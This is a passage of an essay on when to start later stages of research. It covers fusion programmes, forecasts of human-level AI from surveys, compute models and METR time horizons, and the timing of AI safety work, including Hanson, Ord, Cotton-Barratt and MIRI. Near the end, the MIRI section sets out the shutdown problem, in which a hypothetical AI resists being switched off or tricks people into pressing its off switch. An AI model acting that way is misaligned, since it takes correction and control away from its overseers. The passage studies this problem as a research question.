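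Commonwealth's magnets use a superconducting tape that manufacturers couldn't supply in useful amounts when engineers designed ITER. Building a long series of very expensive machines has a serious weakness, because engineers have to fix each design years before the machine runs and can't easily use later inventions. Commonwealth built and tested a full-sized magnet in 2021, before committing to the whole reactor.

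How a self-heating plasma behaves is probably a prerequisite question for any plant of this type. ITER is only one way to answer it, and Commonwealth is betting that a smaller machine, SPARC, can do so sooner. The company originally hoped to run SPARC by 2025. In early 2026 it was installing the main magnets and planned to switch the reactor on in 2027. On that schedule, SPARC is still being assembled in late 2026 and has not yet answered the question.

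Another company, Helion, fires two plasmas into each other and compresses them with magnets instead of using the ring-shaped design. It began work on a power plant in Washington State in 2025 and has promised Microsoft electricity from 2028, both before showing that its method can produce more electricity than it uses. It had expected to show this by 2024 with a test machine called Polaris, but hadn't reported doing so by early 2026. Hanford's builders took the same kind of risk, though Helion's investors would bear much of the loss if its method failed.

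Most fusion companies need the same things, such as a way to make tritium inside the reactor and materials that can survive years of exposure to neutrons. If nobody solves those problems, most of the companies will fail together. By Nelson's arithmetic, if each of 50 companies had an independent 5% chance of building a working plant, there would be a 92% chance that at least one succeeded. Because the companies share these problems, 92% is much too optimistic for the industry, even if 5% is fair for each company.

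### When overlapping pays

Starting a later step early is worth the risk when

(time saved) × (cost of delay) > (chance that the work is wasted) × (cost of the work).

Suppose a demonstration fusion plant costs €20 billion, and there is a 50% chance that ITER's results would make the design useless. Building the plant ten years early would then waste €10 billion on average, which is justified only if each year gained is worth more than €1 billion. Designing it early might cost €1 billion and waste €500 million on average, so design can start much sooner than construction.

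The Manhattan Project was extremely urgent. Brookings puts its cost up to August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, and American spending on the whole war at $3.3 trillion. Four years of the project cost about as much as nine days of the war. Officials who believed that a bomb might shorten the war, or that Germany might build one first, had little reason to save money by going more slowly. Whether the bombs did shorten the war is still disputed.

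Delaying the human genome sequence posed no military danger in 1988. A year's delay would hold back some medical research, but most of that research could begin with the maps. Each year of waiting also made the remaining work cheaper, which the formula leaves out. The National Research Council could therefore recommend waiting to sequence the genome without predicting exactly when sequencing would become affordable.

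Fusion is harder to judge, partly because people disagree about how urgent it is. A further ten-year delay may matter little if the world can replace fossil fuels with wind, solar and ordinary nuclear power, but it would matter a great deal otherwise. Designers should also learn a lot from ITER, which is normally a reason to wait for it. But lessons that arrive in the 2040s are less useful to designers who can learn most of them from a smaller machine in the 2020s.

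Three famous programmes can't show how often either approach succeeds. Writers choose the Manhattan Project as their example of overlap because it worked, and if implosion had failed, Hanford might now be a standard example of waste. Overlap worked less well for the American F-35 fighter. In the 1990s the Pentagon paid for two competing prototypes before it chose a design, much as Nelson had recommended. It then began buying the aircraft long before flight testing was complete, and had to pay to fix faults in jets it had already bought. In 2012 Frank Kendall, the official in charge of the Pentagon's weapons buying, called the decision to buy so early "acquisition malpractice".

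## Forecasting human-level AI from its parts

The value of starting a later step early depends partly on how long the earlier steps will take. ITER's planners could estimate this from a list of machines to build. Nobody has such a list for human-level AI, and Aaronson based his guess of centuries on his impression of the whole task. Other forecasters have split the question into smaller ones, such as when AI will write a good essay or how much computing power human-level AI needs, and used the answers to estimate a date.

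### Listing the parts of a job

People are poor judges of how long even familiar work will take them. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 56, and only about 30% finished by the date they had given. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as it possibly could, they predicted an average of 49 days, a week less than they took.

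Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. When Buehler and his colleagues had people think aloud while predicting when they would finish a job, most described how that job would go and rarely mentioned earlier ones. The bias disappeared when people had to connect their past experience with the current job. It seems to affect mainly predictions about people's own work, since observers tended to predict that others would finish later than they did.

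In five experiments, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans (2004) had people think through the parts of a job before estimating how long it would take. The jobs included holiday shopping, formatting a document and preparing food. Thinking through the parts made the estimates longer, especially for jobs with more parts. People probably forget some of the parts when they picture the whole. Someone who allows three hours to prepare a talk may find that the reading, slides, rehearsal and corrections add up to five hours.

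People knew how to do these jobs. A list of steps to human-level AI may leave out steps that nobody has thought of, which makes the forecast date too early, or include steps that researchers can bypass, which makes it too late.

### Every task or every occupation

Something similar may have happened in the largest surveys of AI researchers, which the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers. Some forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning AI that can do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast the "full automation of labor", when "machines could be built" to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

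The date for full automation should be no later than the date for machines that can do every task. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do everything a surgeon or a lorry driver does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the later date for full automation by saying that it also requires economic deployment. But the definition only requires that somebody *could* build the machines, not that any employer has bought one.

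*AI Impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in AI* explains that different people answered the two questions, so the 69-year gap doesn't mean that any respondent gave inconsistent answers. But both groups came from the same pool of researchers, which makes a difference in expertise unlikely to explain the gap.

The order of the questions might explain why the forecasts for "all occupations" and "every task" differ. The researchers who gave dates for all occupations had first considered several particular ones. Anyone who has just thought about surgery has a hard case in mind, and all occupations can't be automatable until the hardest one is. If five very difficult occupations each have an independent 50% chance of being automatable by 2047, the chance that all five will be is about 3%. Someone who forms a single impression of "every task" may be picturing typical tasks instead of the last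 few to be automated.

If so, the dates for every task are too early by the respondents' own standards. But a list of occupations can also make people imagine machines learning each job separately, as Pinker did with driving. The gap shows that at least one of the two dates is wrong, without showing which. It has appeared in every round:

| Survey taken | Every task, 50% date | Every occupation, 50% date | Gap |
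|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | about 2060 | 2164 | about 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The figures for 2024 come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published that round in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, long before the AI proofs of 2026. It invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though it thinks the definitions and the wording may contribute. It also thinks its sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the places where it finds people to invite.

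The dates for every task have moved nearly twenty years closer since 2016, but this differs less from older opinion than it seems to. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported an earlier survey whose median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Their definition was less demanding, requiring AI to do most human professions about as well as a typical person.

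### How the smaller forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet check these dates for human-level AI, but the predicted dates for some of its parts have passed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 survey, in which 352 researchers also forecast 32 narrower achievements, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. They expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 within ten years.

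Scott Alexander graded these forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly* in about 2023. The researchers had dated six achievements too early and six too late, so they showed no general bias towards optimism or pessimism. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and it did. The only result outside the range they were 90% sure of was that AI still couldn't beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds.

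AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, mostly with different researchers, and the answers were much less accurate. By the time Alexander graded them, AI had reached nine of the achievements earlier than this second group expected and none later. Eight of the nine fell outside the group's 90% ranges. AI had done some of these things before the survey. For example, a program beat top poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey, reached five more achievements that the researchers had expected to take another four to ten years.

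Alexander suspects that the first group was partly lucky. People may call a task "about six years away" when it sounds hard but not impossible, whatever the year. If AI then does the task in 2023, that answer turns out to be much more accurate for people who gave it in 2016 than for those who gave it in 2022. The evidence partly supports this theory. The typical forecast date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys. It would have moved six years if people always gave the same distance, and not at all if they kept to the same date.

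The researchers were also bad at predicting which tasks AI would do first. In the 2022 survey, the correlation between the expected order and the real one was only 0.1 to 0.2. The 2016 forecasts about mathematics turned out even worse than they looked when Alexander graded them. The researchers surveyed that year didn't expect AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals until 2066, but AI proofs from 2026 seem to have reached that standard forty years early. Yet they expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, which hadn't happened when Alexander checked.

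Errors in both directions can cancel out in an average, but the date when AI can do "every task" depends on the last task it becomes able to do. A group that can't identify that task has little basis for predicting the date.

### Ten steps and a 0.4% chance

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043 for transformative AGI to arrive. By transformative AGI they meant roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They estimated the chance of each thing happening, assuming all the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying the chances gives the last column.

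| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and make them in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
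| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Problems caused by AI don't derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

None of the numbers looks extreme on its own, but together they imply that the result is almost impossible. AI Impacts' survey respondents, using a similar definition, had estimated a 50% chance by 2047, only four years after this deadline.

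Yudkowsky had warned against estimates like this years earlier, under the name "multiple-stage fallacy". His example was an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

Yudkowsky's main complaint was that people don't adjust the later chances enough. If Trump survived the first five stages, Silver should have concluded that he had misjudged Trump, and given him much better odds at the sixth. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a forecaster thinks building human-level AI is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it's easy, each of ten steps has a 90% chance, and if it's hard, each has a 30% chance. Before anything happens, every step has a 60% chance, and 0.6¹⁰ is about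 0.6%. But the correct answer is

½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 17%,

which is almost 30 times as high. Success at the first step is evidence that the task is easy, so the second step has a 75% chance, the third 84%, and the last nearly 90%.

Yudkowsky also thought that people hesitate to give any stage a chance close to 100%, and that they forget about other routes. People who forget other routes mistake stepping stones for prerequisites. If each 60% step had a second, independent route with the same chance, each step would succeed 84% of the time, and all ten would succeed about 17% of the time.

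Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had a fair answer to the first complaint, because they had explicitly made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, so multiplying them is correct. Silver's case doesn't prove much either, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. A critic who puts the overall odds of ten steps at even has to give the steps an average chance of about 93%, and should be able to say why. People who consider only the whole goal can overlook how much has to go right.

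So the argument is about whether people can estimate such conditional chances well enough, because small errors in them greatly change the result. Ten steps with a 60% chance each give a combined chance of 0.6%, while ten steps at 90% give 35%. Someone who doesn't know which is closer to the truth is uncertain about the final answer by a factor of nearly 60.

After AI's recent results in mathematics and programming, the 60% chance given to the algorithms seems low. The 16% for cheap operation, which reduced the total more than any other step, also looks too low, because the price of running a model of fixed ability has fallen quickly since 2023. If we raise the first three chances to 95%, 90% and 60%, the final figure rises from 0.4% to about 5%.

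Even if we treat all three steps as certain, the overall estimate only reaches 10%, because the robots and the growth in chips and power together have a 28% chance, and avoiding all five kinds of derailment has a 38% chance. We can't learn much about robots from progress in language models, but someone who only wants to know when AI could do all office work can leave the robots step out.

Whether a derailment prevents human-level AI by 2043 depends on when AI would otherwise have arrived. A war that delays chip production by three years would prevent it if AI would have arrived in 2042, but not if it would have arrived in 2032. Faster technical progress also leaves less time for a derailment to occur. However, the 70% estimate for avoiding delay by regulation may now be too high, because some of the people who expect AI soonest are campaigning for governments to slow it down.

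### One bottleneck

A forecaster can avoid multiplying ten uncertain numbers by looking for the one part that takes longest. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used this approach to estimate when AI would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She assumed that the part that would take longest was getting enough computing power.

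She began by estimating how many calculations it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. Her lowest benchmark was the computing a human brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. Her highest was the computing done by all nervous systems over the history of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Other estimates fell between these and were based on the size of the brain and the way artificial neural networks learn. She gave each benchmark a weight, which produced a spread of possible requirements instead of a single number.

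She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computing, which is when AI arrives in her model. That date depends on how fast spending grows, how fast the price of each operation falls, and how fast better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed. The median estimate was about 2050.

A 2026 review of the model attributed most of its error to one of those rates, the speed of algorithmic progress, and found the other inputs roughly right. The only study available when Cotra wrote, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, had found that the computing needed for a given level of image recognition halved every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate, a halving every two to three years. A 2024 study by Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that for language models, the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months.

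Over ten years, training becomes 16 times as efficient with a halving time of 30 months, about 180 times with one of 16 months, and nearly 33,000 times with one of 8 months. So Cotra's forecast would still have been too late if she had used Hernandez and Brown's figure unchanged.

Suppose human-level AI requires ten billion times as much effective computing as engineers have today, and that spending and cheaper chips together triple the supply each year. Reaching that level would take about 17 years if algorithms improve at Cotra's rate and 11 if they improve at Epoch's. The real difference could be larger, because spending cannot keep growing that fast for 17 years.

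Some critics doubt that the bad input was the real cause. In 2022, before ChatGPT, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She listed about five changes to her model, none of them simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. She said most came from further thought and conversation, not from events. One critic concluded that the model had enough adjustable parts to give whatever date seemed respectable at the time. That is hard to rule out, but it doesn't fit the worst input very well, because Cotra had only one study to choose from.

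Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that the brain's computing power is very weak evidence of how much a machine needs, because engineers won't build intelligence the way evolution did. He may be right about the benchmarks, but the model was still useful because it was specific enough for people to find the error and measure it, which they can't do with a forecast of "many more centuries or millennia".

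### Extending a trend

Cotra now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and produces the best-known alternative to her method. METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take on the same tasks. Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline. A model's "time horizon" is the task length, measured in human time, at which its chance of success is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, however quickly the model works.

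METR first reported in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress has been faster since 2024. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) used doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months in its forecasts. By May 2026 METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

On 20 November METR published results from a longer set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also "getting harder to measure". Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take people about a working week. The length of the tasks that models can do is doubling every 3.6 months.

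A working year is about 50 times as long as a working week, which is 5.6 doublings. If the trend continues, AI would reach tasks that long in mid-2028 at 3.6 months per doubling, or in early 2030 at the older rate of seven months.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used METR's time-horizon trend to forecast when an AI company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. They admitted that nobody knows which horizon this corresponds to, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also noted that people disagree about whether the trend should speed up as AI improves. Kokotajlo had recently reduced the horizon he thought necessary, measured at 80% reliability, from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, that change brought the forecast date about six months closer.

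The tasks may also be a poor sample of a researcher's work. Engineers can most easily train models by trial and error where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. METR therefore added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If research depends on this kind of judgement, AI may keep improving on METR's chart without being able to do a researcher's job.

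*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the trend with data from real work inside AI companies. AI completed 80% of tasks lasting about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's measurements were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Some gap is unsurprising, because METR times people with general skill, and a specialist may work up to ten times as fast.

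A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months each, real work would be about a year and a half behind the chart. That delay would be modest if both were improving at the same rate, but the essay reports that the horizon for OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October 2026. If that continues, the gap will widen. However, a few months is a short record, and researchers may give AI harder work as it gets better, which would hide some of the improvement.

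A third set of data shows steadier progress. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's performance on more than 6,000 written tasks from ordinary jobs. For tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. They project success rates of 88 to 97% on most written tasks by 2030, counting work that is just good enough as a success.

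A simple calculation supports this. The odds of success rose from 1.5 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1 in 15 months, and if they keep growing at that rate for five more years, the success rate will reach 93%. But a project that needs 20 such tasks in a row, with no chance to correct mistakes, would then succeed only about 23% of the time. We can use forecasts for the parts to predict when the whole will arrive only if we also know how the parts depend on each other and who catches the errors.

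### The forecasts in late 2026

The biggest recent change in forecasts came from a measurement of how fast AI development was going at Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there and reported on 5 November that it was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly thanks to AI itself. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version of the report, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

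Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated AI's effect on the pace using METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace had doubled, AI alone would be multiplying it by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Under the forecasters' own model, less than three months old, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November, even with the settings of Kokotajlo, who expected AI soonest of the group.

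They then extrapolated the new data in several ways. Their milestone was an AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027, and staff reports of how much faster AI makes them gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7, the median was February 2027. All the forecasters in the group now expect the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down.

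The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on recent data from Anthropic. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If AI is responsible for the same share of that speed-up, its contribution is a factor between 1.2 and 2.4. Work that would take five years at the old pace would then take about two to four years, before any further acceleration.

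The group's dates have also moved considerably in a year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for roughly that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in November the whole group settled on 2027 for the harder milestone. Forecasts should change with the evidence, but a method whose dates move this much in eleven months could easily produce different ones again.

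The forecasts below disagree partly because they are for different things. The two AI Impacts dates come from its 2024 survey, and those from the forecasting website Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* are from 2026.

| Forecaster | What arrives | When | What the forecast assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | 2027 | Anthropic's speed-up is real and continues, and nobody slows it down |
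| *Quickly, There’s No Time* | the same | under 50% in 2027 | small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot |
| Metaculus | the site's "first general AI system" | October 2032 | a fixed set of tests captures general ability |
| Alexander | AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | even odds by 2034 | AI overcomes its present confusion and lack of initiative |
| AI Impacts | AI better and cheaper at every task | 2042 | researchers can judge the whole at once |
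| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 for experts, 2047 for top forecasters | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | AI better and cheaper in every occupation | 2098 | researchers can judge the whole from a list of jobs |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost | 0.4% by 2043 | all ten steps are necessary |

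Different definitions can't explain the whole gap between the two surveys' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone excludes physical work, which should make it easier to reach than AI Impacts' "every task", yet its experts put it eight years later. They also answered in April and May 2026, with much more recent evidence than AI Impacts' respondents had in 2024. The two groups may disagree about how quickly progress on tests turns into skill at a whole job.

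People inside AI companies expect faster progress than people outside. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff also think AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work by then, while only 5% of American workers think the same about their own jobs. The staff see systems that outsiders don't, but they also chose to work at an AI company and do much of their work in coding, where AI is strongest.

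Cotra, whose model once pointed to about 2050, now says that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She also told Mother Jones that people need more and better evidence above all. *Quickly, There's No Time* considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a real possibility but warns against treating it as the expected case. Its author would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

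All the earliest dates are predictions of what will happen if nobody intervenes. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If that happens, AI will arrive later than they predicted, and nobody will find out whether their extrapolation was right.

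## AI safety research when the deadline is unknown

A method for making advanced AI safe loses most of its value if somebody builds the AI first, whereas a theorem will still be worth proving in fifty years. Safety researchers therefore need some idea of how long they have before they can decide what to do first. Nesov told Aaronson in 2008 that nobody knew whether it was an early stage, and forecasts of human-level AI still range from 2027 to the end of the century.

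### Hanson's case for waiting

By September 2019, Robin Hanson thought it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risks, though he had once thought that study could reduce people's ignorance about AI. He explained in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that people would later know more about how the systems worked and how businesses used them. He added that resources spent now could be used for other things, or saved so that people would have more to work with when the problem was clearer.

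He asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. Founding a field of nuclear strategy then would have been absurd. He thought people should build a field only when the time it takes to build roughly matches the time until they need it.

Hanson accepted one kind of exception. Yudkowsky had argued that AI might improve so suddenly, and in one place, that nobody could influence it once it began. All the useful work would then have to be done beforehand, and since nobody knew the date, it would have to start at once. Hanson agreed that this followed but thought the scenario unlikely, because most innovation consists of many small steps. If human-level AI needs one discovery that could come at any time, and the average wait is 200 years, the chance of it arriving next year is 0.5%, which he thought high enough to justify doing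 something. If it needs thousands of small advances and researchers are only halfway, the chance of it arriving next year is close to zero.

Hanson expected AI to take at least another century, which now looks far too long, but his rule about building a field doesn't depend on that date. The philosopher Toby Ord recalls in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) that Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance about ten years ago, and that it now has hundreds of practitioners. If a field takes ten years to build, one started in 2019 would be ready in 2029. Several current forecasts suggest that is too late for the people who started it, so under his rule, they should have started earlier.

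### Early work on direction and growth

Ord had considered the timing of such work in 2014 and agreed with part of Hanson's case. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* deals with dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. Ord called people nearsighted about time because the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer and then learn that a different kind mattered, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought specific research done in 2014 might well be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later.

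Other kinds of work are more valuable early on. If a movement is training the wrong specialists, correcting this in its second year prevents more wasted training than correcting it in its twentieth. Recruiting can also compound. A field of 50 people that grows by 15% a year has about 200 after ten years, so one extra person at the start becomes about four by the end, if newcomers recruit at the same rate. Ord guessed that work on growth or direction could be ten times as valuable as the average. He also warned that growth levels off, and that a movement growing too fast may lose its original values or collapse.

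Ord gave one reason to start early on the technical problem itself, and he called it serial depth. Builders can't start the tenth storey of a skyscraper until they have finished the ninth, however many builders there are. If safety depends on ten discoveries that each take two years and build on the one before, the work takes 20 years, and hiring ten times as many people in the last two years won't help. Prerequisite questions matter most in this case, but Ord was less sure of this argument than of his other points because nobody knew how long the chain of discoveries was.

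He advised concentrating on direction, skills and growth for about a decade and doing more of the technical research after that. He based this on a survey whose typical respondents gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. Someone who expected human-level AI within ten years would have had no time left to do the research afterward.

### Spreading effort across possible dates

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt thought this advice gave too little weight to the chance of an early date. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compared work that would help if human-level AI came within 20 years with work that would help if it came in 20 to 70 years. Many people would have a chance to prepare for the later date, but only those already working could prepare for the early one.

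He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so a single extra year is worth ten times as much on the smaller total. The value of a little more work on the early case, compared with the later one, is

(relative likelihood) × (relative usefulness of work done now) × (total work on the later case ÷ total work on the early case).

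Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median answers were 0.22 for likelihood, 1.5 for usefulness and 10 for the ratio of total work, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on the early case was about three times as valuable, although his colleagues thought that case less than a quarter as likely.

That calculation assumes that today's work has no effect on how much other people do later. In a second model, he assumed that extra work attracts more work, and that this growth continues until the solution is needed instead of levelling off as Ord expected. In that model, the later case was about one and a half times as valuable as the early one. He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models and suggested separate efforts for different dates instead of one plan for all of them.

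The estimates were too rough to support much more than that. The first model gives 0.12 with everyone's lowest answers and about 150 with everyone's highest. But the argument for hedging doesn't depend on exact numbers. The early case ends in 2035, which is later than several of today's forecasts. Cotton-Barratt also saw why people might avoid such work. If an unlikely early date passes without incident, someone who spent twenty years preparing for it will look foolish, even if the preparation was sensible.

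Money saved for later may be lost before it can be spent. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* adds in its full title that "we should probably be spending more now". It estimated that effective altruist funding grew by roughly 37% a year between 2015 and 2021. That rate seems to favour patience, since it multiplies a fund more than sixfold in six years. But the FTX Foundation, one of the two funders the paper mentioned, collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it.

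By March 2026 Ord was worried about the opposite mistake, that people already working on AI safety might be betting too heavily on an early date, though he thought governments were preparing too little for one. His median date for AI that could transform the world was 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much effect. Ord saw a one in five chance that such AI would arrive within that time, so the book would keep 80% of its expected value. For someone who put the chance at 70%, it would keep only 30%, and that person should write it only if, without that risk, it would do more than three times as much good as the best quick alternative.

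### MIRI puts the foundations first

MIRI, where Yudkowsky works, chose to research basic theory early. In its 2014 research plan, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein called an AI "aligned" if it was smarter than people and reliably pursued goals that were good for them. They believed that designing such a system had "theoretical prerequisites" beyond anything needed to design a misaligned one.

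Soares and Fallenstein didn't think testing would be enough. In one experiment, researchers had a program evolve a circuit to produce a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. Nobody would have seen this in a simulation that included only the parts the designers thought relevant. A system more intelligent than its designers might find much stranger solutions once it left the laboratory, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted people to know exactly what problem it was meant to solve and why it would solve it. Explaining why it would work had to wait until somebody had a design, but they thought work on defining the problem could begin at once.

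MIRI took computer chess as its model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that examines a tree of every possible move and reply and works backwards from the results. No computer could search the whole tree, but programmers now knew what a practical program should approximate. MIRI wanted a similar description of intelligence in general.

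One problem MIRI worked on was how a machine should reason about a world that contains the machine, since the standard theories put the reasoner outside the world it was learning about. Another was the shutdown problem. Suppose a machine gets 10 points for finishing its task and none for being switched off. It will try to stop anyone from pressing the off switch. If it gets 12 points for being switched off, it will press the switch itself or trick somebody into doing so. Giving it 10 points either way removes both incentives, but also leaves it with no incentive to keep the switch working. MIRI had only partial solutions.

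Soares and Fallenstein expected that people might build very capable AI without this theory, so the success of deep learning without a prior theory of learning doesn't refute them. Their prerequisites were for *aligned* AI, and nobody has yet built an aligned system smarter than people, with or without the theory. But they showed only that the theory would make it easier to know that a machine was safe, and a machine might be safe even if nobody could explain why. The theory is therefore at most a prerequisite for being justifiably confident that a machine is safe, and only if no other kind of evidence would be good enough.

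### Why MIRI changed course

In 2017 MIRI began a more ambitious project, most of which it kept private. It looked for a new way to build AI that people could align, without using gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of connections that trains neural networks. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes its executive director, Nate Soares, as writing that the project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory.

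Soares stopped partly because of the slow pace. He wrote that the field worked under a deadline, so researchers who were moving too slowly should give up and try something else. Perutz could spend 22 years on haemoglobin because he had no such deadline. Suppose one safety project takes 30 years and has a 50% chance of success, while a cruder one takes five years and has a 10% chance. If there is a 10% chance of having at least 30 years and an 80% chance of having at least five, the first project has a 5% chance of succeeding in time and the second has an 8% chance. If the chance of having at least 30 years is 50%, the first project is much better.

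The 2020 decision is weaker evidence against foundational work than it looks. MIRI was scaling back the 2017 project but kept studying the questions about agency from its 2014 plan. That year, MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant published a new way of describing agents that doesn't assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. Soares still had some hope for the theory behind the project he was leaving.

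The larger change came in 2023. In *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, wrote that alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI now prioritized policy and public communication over research, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Trying to delay the deadline is reasonable if research can't meet it, though MIRI had far more experience with mathematics than with diplomacy.

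The new plan also put another step before alignment. According to the update, Soares and Yudkowsky thought people shouldn't try to align such AI at their present level of ability. They wanted to improve human intelligence first, perhaps by uploading brains to computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Schons's optimistic date for the first human brain emulation is the late 2040s, so the halt would probably have to last for decades.

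### Studying the systems that exist

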